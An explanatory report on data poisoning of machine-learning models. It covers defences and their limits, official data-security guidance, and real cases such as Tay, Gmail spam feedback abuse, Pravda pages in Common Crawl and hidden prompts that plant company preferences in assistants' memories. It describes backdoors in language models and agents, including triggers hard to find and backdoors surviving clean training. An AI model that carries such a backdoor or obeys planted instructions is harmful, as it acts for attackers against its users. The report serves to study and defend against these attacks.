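Cinà and colleagues sorted more than 70 defences against poisoning for image models into six families. Developers can still look for the effects of poisoned data after training. Some backdoor detectors compare the network's internal representations of samples with the same label. For example, ordinary speed limit signs and stop signs with a sticker may both be labelled "speed limit", but their representations may form two groups. Such groups are easier to find when there are many poisoned samples.

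Other detectors search the finished model for a trigger. For each label, they look for the smallest change that makes the model give that label to many different images. If one label needs a much smaller change than the others, the change may be a trigger. The developer can then retrain the model on clean data or remove the parts of the network that respond to the trigger.

The same search is much harder with a language model. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{15}$ triggers of three tokens, and the developer doesn't know what harmful output to look for. Ordinary tests rarely help, because targeted poison hardly affects unrelated answers. Even a tester who knows the trigger may need many attempts. If the agent runs the attacker's command 8% of the time, the tester needs about 28 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing it at least once.

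Further training seems to remove known backdoors well but unknown ones unreliably. In the 2025 study with 250 documents, training against the language-switching backdoor largely removed it, but the backdoor that Hu and colleagues (2026) planted in agents survived clean training that never contradicted the poison.

### Controlling who can change the data

Every later check can miss poisoned data, so it makes sense to restrict who can add or change data in the first place. The main official guidance on this is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published with partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance.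 *AI Data Security* makes recommendations but reports no tests of how well they work against poisoning.

| Recommendation | Poison it should stop | Poison that could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Sign the original dataset and every revision | Edits by anyone without a signing key | Anything in the data before the first signature, or signed by a dishonest employee |
| Publish a hash of each file and discard files that don't match | Images swapped after a domain changes hands | Images that were already poisoned when the curator calculated the hash |
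| Take snapshots in random order, or freeze edits until someone has reviewed them | Edits timed just before a snapshot | Subtle edits that reviewers accept |
| Trust a picture and caption only if they appear together on many websites | Poison on a few websites | Poison from an attacker who controls many websites |

The agencies also recommend recording every change in a ledger that nobody can edit afterwards. The ledger helps investigators trace a bad sample to its source and find what else that source contributed, but it doesn't block poisoned data. The developer should check the database's certificate before each training run and stop if the check fails.

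Most of these controls are unavailable for text crawled from the open web, because there is no trusted original to sign or hash. The NSA, CISA and FBI call filtering at that scale "a best-effort endeavor" and advise organisations that can't check such data properly not to use it for now. They also recommend anomaly detection, data sanitisation before every training run, and ensembles of models. The experiments above support ensembles only when each poison sample can reach few of the models. Models trained on the same poisoned data may all learn the same mistake.

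The advice to add clean data until it outnumbers the poison and overrides its effect looks doubtful in light of the research. Extra clean text made little difference in the 250-document study, presumably because it didn't contain the trigger. Adding clean data should help when clean and poisoned samples pair the same inputs with different outputs.

The agencies' guidance on data drift says that gradual changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt changes are more likely to be an attack. That may be true on average, but a boiling-frog attack changes the data gradually so that it looks like drift. A water plant operator who follows this advice could dismiss the kind of poisoning that worked in the industrial experiments. Stricter thresholds or a second detector would at least slow the attacker down.

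Limiting how much each contributor can add worked well in Shejwalkar and colleagues' simulations of federated learning. For the company spam filter, a limit of five training emails per sender would force an attacker to use 21 addresses to get 101 dictionary emails into the training set. But new email addresses cost almost nothing, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how well the company checks who is behind each account.

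A small set of trusted data, which outsiders can't influence, lets the developer test each new model before deployment. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues showed that such a set can also help choose a regularisation penalty that reduces the damage from poison. This qualifies a warning by Koh and colleagues that stronger penalties can make a model easier to poison. But the trusted set has to be fairly large. With 500 samples and an error rate of 5%, chance alone typically shifts the measured rate by about one point, so the test can't reliably detect a one-point drop in accuracy. The test will also miss an attack on a single input unless that input is in the set.

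If a test reveals damage, the developer can restore an earlier model, as Kloft and Laskov assumed for the centroid detector. This is easy with a spam filter that retrains every week, but a language model may need an expensive new training run. Gradual poisoning makes it harder to choose a safe version. If an attacker needs 39 weekly poison samples, as in one of the water plant attacks, the model from four weeks before the end has already trained on 35 of them. Going back nine months would remove them all, but the detector would also lose what it had since learned about legitimate changes in the plant.

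## Poisoning recorded outside the laboratory

Some reports of real-world data poisoning show only that someone attempted it. Others show that poisoned data reached a training set, and very few show that it changed a deployed model. News stories and incident databases often fail to distinguish these cases, and they also count attacks that never touch training data. A common example is malware hidden in a downloadable model, which attacks the computer that opens the file and doesn't affect what any model learns.

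### Spammers voting on their own mail

Gmail users can correct the spam filter by marking a message as spam or not spam. Bursztein (2018), writing from inside Google in *Attacks against machine learning*, reports that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly marked huge amounts of spam as not spam. Google saw at least four large attempts to poison the filter this way between late November 2017 and early 2018.

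Unlike the attacker in the SpamBayes experiments, these spammers could influence the labels on their own mail. Anyone can open a Gmail account, so spammers can presumably send mail to their own accounts and mark it as "not spam".

The account is good evidence of attempts, since Google could see the reports arriving. It gives no figure for how much extra spam got through, if any, and only Google could know. Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute, comparing every new classifier with the previous one on the same traffic, and launching it only if it does well on a fixed set of known attacks and normal mail. Gmail also combined several classifiers with a reputation system, so misleading one of them might not have been enough. The attempts may therefore have achieved very little.

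Bursztein also counts abusing feedback to hurt someone else as poisoning. In 2017, for example, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for the CNN app. This corrupted the ratings, but an app store can rank apps by average rating without training a model, and Bursztein doesn't say whether a model was involved.

### Broken ransomware on VirusTotal

MITRE ATLAS, the US non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes a case involving VirusTotal. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Somebody had uploaded many samples to VirusTotal within a short time. The samples all had the same compile time, and their code was between 74% and 98% similar. The researchers concluded that somebody had taken one real sample and produced the variants with metame, a tool that rewrites a program's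 code.

Most of the variants wouldn't run, yet several antivirus vendors began to classify them as the ransomware. MITRE ATLAS concludes that the variants poisoned the data that models use to recognise this family. The experiments in *Trust Under Siege* make that conclusion plausible.

But the vendors' verdicts don't show that any model had learned from the variants, because an existing detector could have flagged them for their resemblance to the original. Showing that a model had changed would require comparing its verdicts on other files before and after it trained on the variants, and the entry contains no such comparison. The entry also names no attacker, gives no date more specific than 2020 and lists no references. Whoever uploaded the files may have wanted to corrupt the training data, or may just have been testing whether the rewritten code would escape detection.

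A second database, AVID (2023), has an entry for the same case, but it copies the description from ATLAS and so doesn't confirm it.

### Tay

The clearest case of a deployed system going wrong is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew within 24 hours because it was posting abuse. According to MITRE ATLAS, Tay used its conversations as training data, and 4chan users coordinated to feed it racist and offensive language. Tay then used similar language towards people who hadn't prompted it.

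Some of Tay's abusive tweets involved no learning, because its "repeat after me" function made it repeat whatever a user typed. MITRE ATLAS says that the attackers used this function to skew the training data, but doesn't explain how the repeated text got back into it. The unprompted messages are much better evidence of poisoning, but the entry doesn't say how many there were and reports no test that gave Tay the same prompts before and after the attack. Poisoning probably explains part of the visible change in Tay's behaviour, but nobody outside Microsoft can say how much.

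Tay was also an unusually easy target because it learned from strangers within hours, apparently with very little checking. The spammers in the Gmail case had to wait for a new version of the filter, which gave Google time to examine the data.

### Pravda pages in Common Crawl

The Pravda network is a collection of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of items of propaganda, partly with AI tools. If a chatbot searches the web before answering, it may find a Pravda page and repeat its claims, which the operator can prevent by blocking the site. But a model trained on Pravda pages might repeat their claims without searching, and blocking the site would not prevent that.

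*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the US think tank the Atlantic Council, notes that earlier investigations had already shown Russian propaganda getting into chatbots' search results, and looks for evidence that it also gets into training data. In November 2024, Common Crawl contained only 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site. A year later it had about 40,000. The Pravda network makes its pages easy to collect by giving crawlers a full directory of them.

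The pages reached an archive from which many developers take training data, but they are a tiny amount of text. A single monthly crawl has about two billion pages, so 40,000 pages would be 0.002% of one crawl, and they accumulated over many crawls. Developers also filter the archive before training.

To find out whether a model had learned propaganda, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, the first sentence of a known article and checked whether it continued with the rest. They chose a model without chat training because chat training can hide what a model has memorised. Unfortunately, its training data ended in December 2023, before Pravda had published most of its articles, so the test couldn't answer the question about Pravda. The researchers tried it on older material instead:

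| Material | In Common Crawl | Reproduced by Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Article by the Russian outlet RT about US "biolabs" in Ukraine | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| "Reliable Russian News", from the Russian Doppelgänger operation | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | No |
| News pages from Glassbridge, a pro-China network | Pages without the article text | No |
| Press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN | Readable text | Almost word for word |

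The RT result is strong evidence that the article was in Meta's training data, because a model is very unlikely to produce a whole article by chance. It doesn't show that the model would repeat the false claim when asked about Ukraine, especially after chat training. The article may not be data poisoning, which requires an intention to influence a model, because RT could have written it purely for human readers. DFRLab considers it almost certain that Pravda intends to influence models.

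The failure with "Reliable Russian News" could mean that Meta filtered the pages out, or that the model trained on them without memorising any. A model is more likely to memorise an article it has seen many times, and 10,000 archived pages might include few repeats of any one article. The test can therefore confirm that a text was in the training data, but can't show that it was absent. Glassbridge's failure occurred because the text of its news pages loads too late for Common Crawl to save it.

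DFRLab predicts that Pravda's pages will almost certainly skew future models, which goes further than this evidence. It cites the 250-document study, but that study used a rare trigger, whereas Pravda's claims about the war in Ukraine compete with everyone else's reporting. Graf and colleagues' experiment with one-sided passages is a closer comparison, and most of the effect on the largest model disappeared after chat training. The prediction is more convincing for subjects that hardly anyone else writes about, and for languages with little text online, which DFRLab also singles out. Testing it will require an open model with more recent training data.

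### False stories that chatbots looked up

In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI search feature told users that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies. Members of the Reddit group r/poisonai had invented the story. OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, attributes the error to data poisoning.

DuckDuckGo's false answer seems to have come from retrieval rather than training. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), the answer cited a false article from a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report. The invented death was dated 7 June, and the database dates the incident to 25 June. A search engine can index a new page and pass it to a model within that time. For the model to have learned the claim in training, a developer would have had to collect the page, train on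 it and release the new model in under three weeks. DuckDuckGo said somebody had "deliberately tricked" the feature, and it fixed the result.

Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who, as an experiment, spent 20 minutes writing a web page that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Less than 24 hours later, Google's Gemini app was repeating the claim. Despite the title, Gemini almost certainly got the claim from a web search. Asking the same model again with web search switched off is an easy way to check such a case. If the false claim persists and the model had no other access to the page, the claim probably came from training.

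Companies also try to influence what assistants remember about a user. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (2026) reports that Microsoft examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different hidden prompts from 31 companies. The prompts were behind buttons that offer to summarise a page with AI. Clicking a button also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. How well this worked varied between assistants and over time. Microsoft calls it "AI recommendation poisoning", but the instruction goes into one user's stored memory and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

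These attacks can do real harm, and they are much easier than poisoning a large model's training data. But their success provides almost no evidence about whether the same false page would survive filtering and influence a model trained on it.

### Poison Fountain, Reddit and Nightshade

Some people now openly try to corrupt training data as a protest against AI companies. Futurism reported in January 2026 on Poison Fountain, a project intended to feed companies' web crawlers poisoned data that would damage the models trained on it. The article repeats a claim, made by a source to the news site The Register, that the project's members work for major US AI companies. The article reports no evidence that any model has got worse.

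The Reddit group, created in January 2026, had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Reddit took no action against it because it considers the posts obvious satire. One post said that Vance had died aged 205. People will recognize the joke, but a program that collects training text may not detect it, though a quality filter might still reject the page for other reasons. The group's only documented success is the DuckDuckGo answer, which didn't require any training.

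TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that commercial models are hard to poison because companies filter and review their data. It describes systems for hospitals and banks as a greater concern, since they often learn from narrower datasets with fewer checks. This is consistent with the experiments on small training sets, but the article gives no example of an attack on such a system.

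Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) built Nightshade, a more sophisticated form of protest, so that artists could make their pictures harmful to image generators that train on them without permission. It slightly changes the pixels in a picture of a dog, for example, so that a model represents it like a picture of a cat. The caption is still "dog", so a generator that trains on enough of these pictures starts to draw cats when a user asks for dogs. The alteration is similar to feature collision, except that the attacker wants to change what the generator draws for a word instead of getting one photo misclassified.

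In the experiments, fewer than 100 poisoned pictures were enough to corrupt what Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator, produced for a prompt. Such generators train on enormous numbers of pictures, but only a small share illustrate any one word, and the poisoned pictures have to outweigh only that share.

These results come from models that the researchers poisoned themselves. An artist who posts altered pictures usually can't find out whether a company trained on them, so any effect on a commercial generator is hard to measure from outside. TechRadar says that artists have embraced such tools but names no commercial model that the tools have damaged. Image processing before training might also weaken the poison. *Data poisoning*, a guide by the security company Vectra AI, cites a 2024 preprint in which ordinary software for enlarging images weakened the protection that such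 tools as style cloaks give an artist's work. Those tools work differently from Nightshade, so the result doesn't show whether Nightshade's poison would survive the same processing.

### What practitioners say

Companies worry about poisoning even though few cases are on public record. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed people at 28 organisations and found that most lacked the tools to protect their machine-learning systems. When asked which attack would hurt them most, more organisations chose poisoning than any other attack. These answers measure concern about poisoning, which the researchers suspect was partly due to the fame of the Tay case.

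*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 139 practitioners about actual attacks as well as concerns, and found that attacks on deployed systems happen. But a survey can only find attacks that someone noticed and was willing to report, and practitioners may not distinguish poisoned data from data that is merely poor in quality.

In a later survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), Grosse and colleagues asked 271 practitioners how their organisations use AI and compared the answers with research on the six most-studied attacks, including poisoning and backdoors. Every kind of attack was relevant to some practitioners, but researchers often assumed the attacker had information that would rarely be available in practice. Some companies run systems that an attacker could poison, but success rates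 from white-box experiments may be far higher than an attacker would achieve against those systems.

### Are the assumptions realistic?

Cinà and colleagues make a related criticism in their survey of poisoning research. They write that some researchers assume the attacker can change nearly all of the training data, and that many attacks have been tried only on small laboratory problems. They call for more realistic assumptions and applications. Shejwalkar and colleagues make a similar case about federated learning.

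The recorded cases support this criticism. Spammers pressed a button many times, somebody ran a ready-made tool on one ransomware sample, and 4chan users typed insults. None of these methods needed gradients or a copy of the victim's training data. In a similar case of evasion recorded in MITRE ATLAS, people running phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, made simple changes to brand logos by hand. The altered logos got past the part of a commercial detector that compares logos, although other parts still caught the sites. Researchers who study only the mathematically strongest attack may therefore miss the simpler methods that attackers use.

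A successful attack may leave no record. A targeted attack or a backdoor barely changes a model's results on ordinary tests, so the victim has no reason to investigate. Even a victim who finds poison may prefer not to disclose it. Tay became famous because its failure was public and obvious, and the DuckDuckGo answer was absurd enough to make the news. A backdoor known only to its attacker would attract no such attention. The recorded cases are crude, but they are a biased sample, so they don't show that all attacks are crude.

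Some poisoning attacks may go undetected, but the lack of well-documented examples can't show that hidden attacks exist, let alone that they are common, because there would also be no examples if nobody had tried. An untargeted attack that ruins a model's accuracy is hard to miss, so the lack of examples is at least weak evidence that such attacks are rare or usually fail. It is much weaker evidence about backdoors.

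Investigators can look for poison without waiting for a model to malfunction. DFRLab searched a public archive for known propaganda, and a dataset maintainer could check whether images on expired domains have changed. Neither method would find an unknown attacker's text among billions of ordinary pages. Only the owner of private training data can check it for poison.

White-box experiments can help defenders choose between two defences even if nobody knows how common attacks are. But a company deciding whether to spend its security budget on preventing poisoning or password theft also needs to know how likely each is.

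### No reliable incidence figure

There appears to be no reliable figure for how often poisoning happens. Vectra AI looked for one in the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, the 2026 AI survey by the training organisation SANS, Stanford's 2026 *AI Index* and published surveys by the analyst firms Gartner, Forrester and IDC, and found none. The word "poison" doesn't appear in the World Economic Forum's 64-page report. Vectra AI sells security products and would presumably have liked to quote a large number, so its failure to find one is more believable. A figure may still exist in a source the company didn't check.

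Incident databases provide limited evidence of poisoning outside the laboratory. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) combined earlier reports with newly collected ones into a database of only 32 AI security incidents of all kinds. MITRE ATLAS is larger, with 68 case studies in July 2026 by Vectra AI's count, but it mixes real incidents with exercises by researchers, such as Carlini and colleagues' study of expired domains.

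Retellings of a case can blur the distinction between an exercise and a real attack. Trend Micro, a security company, describes one case it contributed to the MITRE ATLAS catalogue as based on a "real-world data poisoning attack" on an AI model in the cloud, but the catalogue lists it as an exercise. The company's researchers had found more than 8,000 stores of software packages exposed on the internet, about 70% of which let outsiders change the contents. An attacker could have used this serious weakness to replace a model, but the entry reports no poisoned training data.

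A proper estimate of how common poisoning is would need a sample of training pipelines, an agreed definition of an attack and some idea of how many attacks go unnoticed. Suppose a survey of 300 randomly chosen companies found no cases. By the usual statistical rule, up to about 1% of all companies could still have noticed an attack. If companies notice only one attack in ten, up to about 10% could have suffered one. The 10% figure depends almost entirely on the assumed detection rate, which nobody has measured for poisoning in working systems.
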